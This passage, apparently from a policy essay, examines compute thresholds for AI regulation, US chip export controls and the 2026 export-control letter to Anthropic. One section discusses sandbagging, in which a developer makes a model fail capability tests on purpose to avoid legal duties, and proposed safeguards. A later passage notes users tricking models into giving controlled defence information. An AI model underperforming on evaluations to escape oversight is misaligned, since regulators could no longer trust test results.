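Developers also keep changing their models. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) finds no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, and suggests comparing the two versions' abilities or their answers to the same questions. This would measure the effect of a change directly, whereas the Commission's rule for modified models is based on how much compute the change required. But regulators would still have to decide how much difference is enough, and extensive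 testing after every update would be slow and expensive. Further training can also make a model narrower, so one that was above the threshold might later drop below it.

A generality score is also unavailable until the model exists, whereas a programmer chooses a key length before writing the product and a developer can estimate training compute before training starts. A regulator could therefore use a generality score to help decide whether a company may release a model, but could not use the score alone to decide whether the company may begin training it.

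### Scores that are too low or too high

Companies normally want their models to score high because customers compare scores. If a high score brought legal duties, some companies would have a reason to make a model fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A vendor in the 1990s could not easily hide a longer key, because the product would have produced the wrong output in the State Department's test. But when an AI model gives a wrong answer, testers cannot tell from the answer alone whether the failure was deliberate or shows a real limit.

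Burden and colleagues recommend testing in controlled conditions with restricted access to the questions. Hobbhahn and colleagues also propose safeguards against companies that underperform deliberately. A regulator could compare the official results with those the company advertises, since a large difference would be hard to explain. This comparison would work less well for a model that a company kept for its own use and never advertised.

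Contaminated test data causes the opposite error and can make a narrow model look more capable than it is. If the questions were in the model's training data, it may have memorized the answers. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how unusual each question was, so that evaluators could see whether a model did suspiciously well on familiar ones. This helps detect contamination but does not remove it, and their questions came from benchmarks that other researchers had already published.

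Private questions are a better protection, and Burnell and colleagues recommend them along with independent checks of the results. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that regulators might include some, and propose updating the tests, reference model and threshold every six months. But a developer could not run a test with private questions in advance to find out whether the law applied to its model. The State Department didn't have this problem, because it could explain its test openly and still send each vendor a new random key, for which a computer could work out the correct output in moments. An AI regulator would need thousands of new questions, with reliable answers and a fair rating of each question's difficulty.

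## Does a numerical threshold keep its meaning as AI capability spreads?

Training compute is much easier to measure than generality, so lawmakers have mostly settled for it. The figure for a given model never changes, but each year developers can do more with 10^25 FLOP, and more of them can afford it.

### How fast does the compute needed for an ability fall?

Better training methods and better data both reduce the compute needed to reach a given test score, but estimates of the speed vary enormously.

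Several later papers rely on a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, who compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of a sixfold fall each year, with a range from no fall to a fiftyfold one. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives a rough guess of a tenfold fall each year, most likely between twofold and fiftyfold.

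The lowest and highest estimates measure different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. With the data and model size held fixed, he found that the compute needed fell about 1.6-fold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracked the models that had reached each level of ability with the least compute so far, and found that the compute needed halved every two months. That result depends on weights the author chose subjectively. MIRI also campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence, so it isn't neutral.

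The broader measures are more relevant to a regulator. Epoch AI thinks most of the gain may come from better data, which Gundlach's method deliberately leaves out, and a model that stays under a threshold because of good data is no less capable. But the broader measures are also less reliable, because developers often keep their training compute secret and some tune their models to do well on tests. A critic of an earlier estimate by the same Epoch AI author argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

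### When does a model under the line catch up?

Suppose a developer first achieves some worrying ability with *C* FLOP, the legal threshold is *T*, and the compute needed halves every *h* months. A model just under the threshold can have the same ability after *t* months, where

*t* = *h* × log2(*C* / *T*)

If an ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the compute needed to produce it must fall tenfold to reach a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. That takes 3.32 halvings, or about 28 months if each halving takes 8.4 months. The other estimates of the halving time give very different answers.

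| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Years to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 | Years to fall from 10^26 to 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 18 months | 4.9 | 14.7 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7-fold | 8.4 months | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 2 months | 0.6 | 1.7 |

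The formula assumes that somebody trains the smaller model, and that better methods help equally at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on the second assumption. Its experiments suggest that for training runs of about 10^16 FLOP, ten years of better methods may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only 20, less than hardware improved over the same time. For the largest runs, Ho and colleagues put the gain at 22,000. Much of the difference comes from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with training compute.

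If that pattern holds, developers with small budgets benefit less than the table implies, and the last column overstates the pace. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolated from them to 10^23, which Epoch AI calls heroic.

A threshold in FLOP also does not account for price. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. Combined with a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, that would cut the cost of a $100 million training run to about $7 million a year later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that even if efficiency rose only threefold a year, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors who watched only the biggest clusters would have missed the smaller training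 run. *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds, and that the approach would probably fail if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### Gains that a training figure misses

Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can cut the compute needed for a given capability much faster than the yearly averages suggest. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model distilled from the larger BERT, which kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute. The same saving would reduce a model's training compute from 10^26 FLOP to about 3 × 10^24, well under the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Because distillation requires a stronger model, it helps developers who are catching up more than those in the lead. A threshold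 can therefore still catch the first model with a new ability, even if it misses later models distilled from it.

Existing compute thresholds also leave out computation at the time of use. A model can often do better if it works through a problem at length or makes many attempts and picks the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the thresholds and finds that all of them count training compute and none attaches a duty to computation at the time of use. This extra computation is a real cost at present, because the user pays for it again with every question. But *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling five- to tenfold a year. If a small model needs 100 attempts to match a large one today, then at that rate those 100 attempts would cost as much in two to three years as a single attempt does now. Someone who needs only a few hard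 answers may choose to pay today's price rather than wait.

Further training of an existing model takes even less compute, typically less than 1 per cent of what was used to train the original, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, that means less than 10^23 FLOP, the lowest figure in the European guidance, and far below the one-third share at which the Commission makes the modifier responsible. The paper also quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

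### Published weights

Publishing a model's weights does not change whether the model exceeds a training-compute threshold, because the compute used to train it stays the same. But once people have downloaded the weights, a regulator can do little about who uses them or how they alter them.

Open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. Epoch AI finds that the lag on its own index has averaged four months since January 2026, up from its earlier estimate of three. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks that open and closed models can complete.

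The lag is longer on some tests. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model for hacking and computer security matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* found, across 17 benchmarks, a lag of four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen. All these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that have already been evaluated, so the lag behind models that companies keep to themselves may be greater.

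Even ten months is shorter than most of the catch-up times in the table, so someone who wants an ability that only the largest models have can usually get it sooner by waiting for a downloadable model than by waiting for training to become cheap. For now, a threshold stops limiting access to an ability mainly because a developer somewhere releases a model that may itself be above the threshold. Lowering the threshold would not help with that unless the law also restricted publication and applied to developers in other countries.

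### More and more models over the line

Large models are becoming common while small ones gain abilities. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that if this growth continued until 2030, the largest training runs would use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as they do now.

The EU set its 10^25 FLOP threshold to identify the most advanced models. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above it, according to the Longterm Wiki. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. Each H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP a second at its rated speed, so together they could do 10^25 FLOP in about two hours and 10^26 in less than a day. A hundred H100s could reach 10^23, the Commission's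 indicator of a general-purpose model, in under two weeks. Real training runs often achieve less than half the rated speed, but many universities and small companies could still reach 10^23.

A regulator would have to raise the threshold about fivefold a year to keep it limited to the most advanced models but, on Epoch AI's best guess, cut it tenfold a year to keep covering models of the same ability. After one year, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of 50. The people who set the encryption limits faced a similar choice between what customers needed and what the NSA could read, and they never found a key length that worked for both.

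### The chip limits of 2022

Since October 2022, the United States has used performance figures to decide which AI chips companies may sell to China. These controls are the closest recent test of a numerical export limit, and the government has had to revise them repeatedly.

| Date | Main numerical test | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Performance of 4,800 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes a second | Keep the best AI chips from China |
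| October 2023 | Performance of 4,800, or lower figures combined with density | Catch redesigned chips and clusters of small ones |
| January 2026 | Performance under 21,000 and memory speed under 6,500 gigabytes a second | Decide which chips get a case-by-case review |
| November 2026 | Total performance above 12,000,000 | Limit what Chinese companies can rent abroad |

*Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes one aim of the first rule as strangling the Chinese AI and supercomputing industries by cutting off high-end chips. A chip needed a licence only if it passed two thresholds. The first was for its processing speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The second was for how fast it exchanged data with other chips, which matters because developers train large models on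 thousands of chips at once.

Nvidia's A100 met both criteria for restriction. Before the end of the year, the company was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed just as fast but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It later offered the H800, a slowed version of the H100. Both chips were legal to export to China and good enough for serious work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, one of the strongest of its time, on 2,048 H800s.

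CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* faults officials for underestimating how far a developer could get with many weaker chips, a wasteful method that works, and for relying too heavily on link speed, which a manufacturer could understate or make adjustable after the sale. To prevent much the same trick in the 1990s, the State Department had barred exportable software from letting users change the key length.

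### Redefining the limit

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the test after finding that some chips outside the rule could train AI models nearly as well as chips the rule covered. The new rule dropped link speed, so any data-centre chip with a performance rating of 4,800 or more, including the A800 and H800, now needed a licence.

The bureau also added a measure of density, which is the performance rating divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without it, a buyer could have replaced one chip rated 4,800 with three rated 1,600. A chip rated 1,600 now fell into the most restricted group if its density was at least 5.92, meaning its area was about 270 square millimetres or less. A second group covered weaker chips, starting at a rating of 2,400, or at 1,600 for denser designs. Companies could send these to China if they notified the bureau and it did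 not object within 25 days.

The bureau expected ordinary consumer chips to gradually become fast enough to fall under its rule, so it exempted chips rated below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. Wassenaar members kept adding similar exceptions, based on a product's purpose, to their encryption entry. The bureau also had to replace its definition with a more precise one because companies had complained that there were several ways to count a chip's operations.

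Nvidia then designed the H20, with a rating of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just under the second group's limits of 2,400 and 3.2. Its raw arithmetic speed was roughly 15 per cent of the H200's, so it was a poor chip for training, but it had fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished model. Like the compute thresholds in AI laws, the limits did not properly account for the computation used to run models, because officials had designed them around training just as developers were starting to gain more from computation at the time of use.

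In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on certain high-bandwidth memory. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20, although the chip was under the published limits. In July the government said it would grant licences.

### From refusal to case-by-case review

The government then loosened its controls with a rule published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026). The rule ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences to send chips such as the H200 to China. Officials would instead judge each application individually if the chip had a performance rating under 21,000 and a memory speed under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200's rating is about 15,800, more than three times the threshold that had defined the most restricted group.

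The new ceiling came with conditions. The exporter must certify that shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has sold for use in the United States, and that they will not delay American customers' orders. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers so that barred companies cannot use the chips remotely. The government had also attached conditions when it raised the encryption limit to 56 bits in 1996, requiring promises about key recovery.

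The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* argues that the chip sales will help China develop better models and that the conditions will be hard to enforce. The government argued that the policy preserved American leadership while keeping some control over the quantity sold. Either way, the policy changed because of a new judgement about trade and security, not because the chip had become less useful for training AI.

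### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can pay to use one in another country. For years this was mostly lawful. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Bureau of Industry and Security had held since 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, narrows that position considerably. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers those companies' foreign subsidiaries. Data centres that already provided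 such access have 90 days to get a licence.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total performance rating of 12,000,000, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit. That is about 760 H200s. Running at their full rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic, these chips would take about five months to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than four years to perform 10^26. So under the rule, Chinese companies can rent enough computing power to train a modest model but not, for now, one of the largest. If Epoch AI's best guess is right, the same allowance will yield ten times as much ability per FLOP by late 2027, and the bureau will have to decide whether to lower it.

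The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Shipments to American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports them.

One exception resembles a line between narrow and general AI. The licence requirement for data centres does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The bureau thinks these systems pose less of a threat. But the chips are the same whatever they run. A company that rents 5,000 chips to recommend videos could use them at night to train a chatbot, so someone has to check what customers are doing with them.

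### Did the chip limits work?

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken into China. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in during 2024, with 140,000 as its middle estimate. Such a wide range is weak evidence about scale, though even 10,000 chips would be enough to train a large model. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* describes methods less risky than smuggling. The Chinese company iFlyTek, which was on an American blacklist, rented access to A100s through third parties, and other companies have reportedly bought chips through intermediaries.

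There is also evidence that the limits constrained Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Companies probably would not have bought the H20 or rented chips abroad if they could have bought something better at home. The accompanying controls on chipmaking equipment had mixed results. CSIS reports that one firm blamed a shortage of "bottleneck equipment" for stalled operations. Yet in September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China, well beyond the 14- to 16-nanometre level at which the controls were meant to stop Chinese production.

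Kimi K3.1 Pro lagged the frontier by 93 days, so the chip controls did not keep Chinese developers far behind. The controls may still have had an effect, because without them the gap might have closed or reversed. They probably raised costs and slowed Chinese developers somewhat, much as the National Research Council concluded about encryption controls in 1996, and the length of the delay is just as hard to estimate. The chip controls also had an advantage over a limit on models, because chips cannot be downloaded.

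### What a threshold is still good for

The best argument for a compute threshold is that it is easy to apply and gives regulators early notice, so they can ask for better security before there are any weights to steal. Officials do not need to understand how the model works, and most companies can see at once that they are far below the threshold.

A threshold can still be useful even if smaller models catch up. If new abilities usually appear first in the largest training runs, the runs above the threshold are the ones to test. Governments and companies then have the catch-up time shown in the table to repair vulnerable software or prepare for misuse before the ability is widely available. On the middle estimates, that period is one to two years for a tenfold gap in compute, or several months if someone publishes a comparable model first.

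This argument depends on the largest training runs continuing to produce the most capable models, which is less certain than it was. Epoch AI observes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which it attributes mainly to better data. A developer with unusually good data could therefore be the first to reach a new ability with a training run below the threshold, and there would be no warning.

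Regulators can adjust a numerical threshold fairly quickly. The bureau replaced its first chip test within about a year, although Wassenaar members have left the 56-bit threshold in place since 1998. But by then Nvidia had spent that year selling the A800 and H800 to Chinese companies, which kept the chips. Adjusting a compute threshold would likewise come too late for any model whose weights were already public.

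## What happened when the United States applied export controls to AI models?

The chip rules cover the hardware that developers use to train models. The Commerce Department has also tried three times to control AI software itself, each time using a different method to specify what the control covered. In January 2020 it described one narrow use in words. In January 2025 it set a compute threshold for models whose developers keep the weights private. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter that named two models without defining a category. None of these controls appears to be in force today.

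| Control | Where the line fell | What needed a licence | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geospatial software, January 2020 | Four features, described in words | Exporting the software anywhere except Canada | Expiry date of January 2023, with no later renewal listed |
| Model weights, January 2025 | Closed models above 10^26 FLOP, or above the most advanced published model if that used more | Sending the weights abroad | Never enforced, and repealed in November 2026 |
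| Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by name | Giving any foreign person access | Withdrawn after 18 days |

### One use, described in words

The 2020 control covered programs that train a neural network to find objects in geospatial imagery, such as pictures taken by drones. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), a program needed a licence only if it had all four of these features:

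- a graphical screen on which the user picks out examples of an object, such as a vehicle or a house;
- a step that evens out differences in scale, colour and rotation among the examples;
- training of the network on those examples;
- a search for further objects that works by matching patterns of rotation.

The security entrepreneur Dave Aitel, in *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI*, complained that this description contained no numbers. He thought a good control should give exporters a figure, such as the size of the features on a chip. The control covered only programs with all four features, which weakens his objection that almost any machine-learning project has the first three. His better objection was that the control would not cover the same code when it was used to analyse medical scans or images from a computer game. He argued that controlling one use of a technique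 achieves less when the technique has many other uses.

The control's narrow wording left nearly every other AI developer unaffected, but the control also looks easy to evade. A seller could probably have avoided it by replacing the graphical interface with typed commands.

The bureau put the software in a holding category, which lets it control an item quickly before writing a permanent entry. The control lasts one year, and the bureau can extend it for two more if the United States has proposed the same control to its partners, in this case the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States made the proposal in time, but the members did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explains that their limited meetings in 2021 left too little time to discuss it. The bureau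 extended the control to January 2023 so that American officials could try again in 2022, the year Russia began blocking updates to the Arrangement's lists.

The geospatial control has probably lapsed. In June 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the table of items in this category, still listed it with an expiry date of 6 January 2023. The table also still listed an epoxy whose control was due to end in 2016, so a listing does not mean that a control is in force.

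### Closed models above 10^26 operations

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before it left office. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also required a licence to send the weights of certain closed models (those whose weights are not published) to any country. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reports that the threshold was 10^26 operations of training compute, which the Bureau of Industry and Security considered a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. The rule did not test how many different tasks a model could do, although the bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes the covered models as "dual-use".

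The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model trained with less compute than the most advanced open-weight model. The threshold could therefore rise without a new rule, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains. If the most advanced open-weight model had been trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 would have needed no licence, while one trained with 5 × 10^26 still would have.

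This was an intelligent answer to the problem of foreign availability, which the 1996 encryption rules had let officials ignore. The Diffusion Rule took account of the models foreigners could already download, but it measured them by compute rather than ability. If a Chinese developer had matched the best closed models with only 5 × 10^25 FLOP and published the weights, the threshold would not have moved, even though the control would have achieved much less. A developer would also have needed to know how much compute went into somebody else's model, which companies often keep secret.

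Because open weights were exempt, a company needed a licence to put its weights on a server in a friendly country but not to release them to the whole world. Published encryption code was exempt because officials cannot usefully license copies of something anyone can download, and the same reasoning presumably applied to open weights. Few companies would give away their most valuable product to avoid a licence, so the loophole probably mattered less in practice than the rule's wording suggests.

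Nobody found out how well the rule worked. In May 2025 the Trump administration said the rule had "stifled American innovation" and announced plans to rescind it. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted that the department had told officials not to enforce the rule but had not changed the text of the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not formally remove the entry for model weights until 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted the renting of chips. The bureau also confirmed then that it had never enforced the Diffusion Rule.

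### Eighteen days in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse, and gave a smaller group Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. According to TechSpot, Fable 5 had been available for three days when the government intervened.

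On 2 June 2026, the administration issued an executive order inviting developers to work voluntarily with the government before releasing advanced models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) notes that the order disclaimed any licensing of AI. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence.

The Commerce Department used an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs an export licence for a named item. The department can send such a letter confidentially and without publishing a rule. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed this one, and Anthropic received it at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that another American company had warned senior officials of a weakness in the safeguards that limit the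 model's use for hacking.

The letter covered every foreign person, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not cover permanent residents, whom export law treats like citizens. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running. Greenberg Traurig warned that its clients might have a similar problem. If a company had built Fable 5 into its internal software, a foreign employee in Chicago could reach the model without logging in to it.

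The government explained little in public, so the fuller account comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in the outcome. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Bloomberg published the text four days later. The letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave that concern a factual basis.

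Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the concern. It said that officials had described only a narrow problem, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the government was worried about. It also argued that no developer can yet make safeguards perfect, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to create a fair and transparent process.

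The comparison with GPT-5.5 resembles the old argument from foreign availability but is weaker, because OpenAI is also an American company and the department could have sent it a letter too. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the government treated similar models differently, but a control might still have worked.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not lift the restriction on Fable 5, so for a few days the public version stayed off while officials allowed some use of Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. This makes some sense because officials knew who the partners were.

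Another developer, apparently OpenAI with GPT-5.6, announced the same day that it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. It called this a short-term step. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe it as an extension of the restrictions on Anthropic, but Mayer Brown's account mentions only a request. The developer may have seen little difference between the two, because Anthropic had just lost its best product overnight.

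The Commerce Department withdrew the control on both Anthropic models on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

### What the letter cost, and what a name leaves out

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the episode damaged foreign trust in American AI and that the damage will be hard to repair. They point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the day after the letter and advertised it as free of borders. Z.ai cannot have built the model in a day, so the letter affected at most the timing and the advertising. A Japanese developer promoted its own model as carrying no risk of export controls. Foreign encryption vendors had used American controls in their advertising in the same way. Graylin and Rosenwasser give no figures for how many customers switched.

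They also claim that a ban on foreign nationals bars most engineers at the leading American laboratories from their own models, because up to 70 per cent of the technical staff were born abroad. That overstates the effect, since the letter did not apply to the many people born abroad who have become citizens or permanent residents. The letter could still have stopped a good deal of work, because a laboratory cannot easily develop a model that some of its engineers may not access.

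Because the letter named two products, the department didn't have to define anything, and nobody had to count operations or decide whether a model was general. The department could act within days of hearing about a problem, whereas it waited three years for a Wassenaar decision on the geospatial control. It could also change the letter quickly, and did so twice.

But naming a product gives other developers no guidance. A company planning a release in June 2026 could not look up a threshold, run a test or read a description to find out whether it would get the next letter. Encryption vendors in the early 1990s had a similar problem with the State Department's unwritten practices, although they at least knew that they could export 40-bit encryption. Naming the product also meant that the letter would not have covered Anthropic's next model, however similar, so each new model would have required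 another letter.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

The letter treated a foreign person's use of the models over the internet as an export, and it is doubtful that the regulations allow this. They cover the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one either. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

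The department's argument was stronger for Anthropic's own staff. An engineer who handles the weights has the technology itself, so giving a foreign engineer access to the weights is probably a release.

The bureau's earlier opinions on cloud computing also count against the letter. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised companies that letting foreigners use software over a network is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. An agency can change its position, and Congress has exempted export controls from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and invite comments. But a confidential letter to one company is a strange way to reverse advice that an industry depends on.

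The department might answer that giving access to a model can amount to transferring it, because of distillation. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and others of extracting its models' abilities this way. Harvard Law Review responds that, under the regulations, giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes work back from object code to source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make sharing a model's answers count as sharing its weights.

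The comparison is a good one, though distillation may be easier than recovering source code, and a court might care about that difference. The argument's bigger weakness is that it does not fit what the letter did. Distillation takes a very large number of queries, so a control designed to prevent it would limit the volume of use or target rival laboratories. It would not need to stop a Canadian paralegal from asking a few questions.

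### Controlling the answers instead

Another theory avoids the problem of release. Export law restricts information needed to develop or produce a controlled item, such as a radar or a missile part, regardless of who or what wrote it. If a model gives a foreign user such information, the answer itself may be a controlled export. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that this is already the law, and that the exporter is normally the company that runs the model, even if a user tricked the model into answering.

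The Law Reform Institute, whose staff wrote the article, tested models from four leading American developers with the help of an expert on the munitions rules. Every model produced information that would probably need a licence in at least one category of defence equipment. The testers did not build anything to find out whether the information was correct, so the results are stronger evidence that the legal problem exists than that the answers were dangerous.

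Under the theory, a rule about answers would fall mainly on general models without having to define generality, because a chess program cannot explain how to build a radar, while a model that has learned from most of the internet may be able to. The rule would be very hard to obey, however. An expert can take hours to decide whether one technical document needs a licence, and the decision depends on the reader's nationality and location. A chatbot would have to make this decision for every answer, and its users can lie about who and where they are. Much of what a model writes is already public and so exempt, but the model can combine public facts into something new that is not exempt.

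The Commerce Department did not rely on this theory in its letter. It required a licence for the two models themselves and listed no controlled items that their answers might help someone make.

### The powers that the letter cited

The letter relied on two legal powers, and neither fits well. One is a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when an item might end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. That does not explain why Norwegian or Japanese users needed a licence. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the regulation against every foreign person.

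The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It fits better because it is not tied to particular countries, and an AI model with unusual hacking abilities could plausibly qualify. The bureau described its extension of the geospatial control as consistent with the same part of the Act, although Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes New 0Y521 Control on Certain Machine Learning* had stressed that the original control used the older holding category. But the section does not settle whether a model is exported when it answers a question over the internet.

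A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau explicit power to regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the bureau does not have this power yet. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write a power into law just to settle whether it exists. The bureau's actions in November also suggest that it lacks the power. To limit the renting of chips, it required licences for shipping them to data centres, so it did not have to claim that renting out computing power is itself an export.

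The government could also have tried the law behind its financial sanctions, which it already uses to restrict some cloud services to Russia. Harvard Law Review considers this an even weaker legal basis, because that law exempts informational materials. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a small San Jose company that builds AI tools for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. It was an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked a federal court in Washington, DC, to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcing it. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it had built into its platform, and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform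 Act. Legion also raised free-speech claims.

The department withdrew the control a week later. No ruling or dismissal in the case seems to have been reported since. If the case is still pending, the government can argue that there is no longer any order to vacate, much as it did in *Bernstein* after relaxing the encryption rules. A court might then dismiss the case without deciding whether access is an export, and the department could send another letter on the same legal grounds.

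The department also does not appear to have published general criteria for controlling AI models. In June, Mayer Brown suggested that once officials knew which technical features worried them, they could describe those features in the holding category that the bureau had used for geospatial software, so that every developer could see which models were controlled. The November rule would have been an obvious place for such an entry, but Morrison Foerster's list of its main changes includes the removal of the entry for model weights and no replacement.

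In its November rule, the bureau followed a presidential order and replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". If Congress passed Sanders and Casar's bill, American law would use nearly the same term for almost any AI and for the one kind the bill would ban.

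## Would the Bernstein argument protect AI models?

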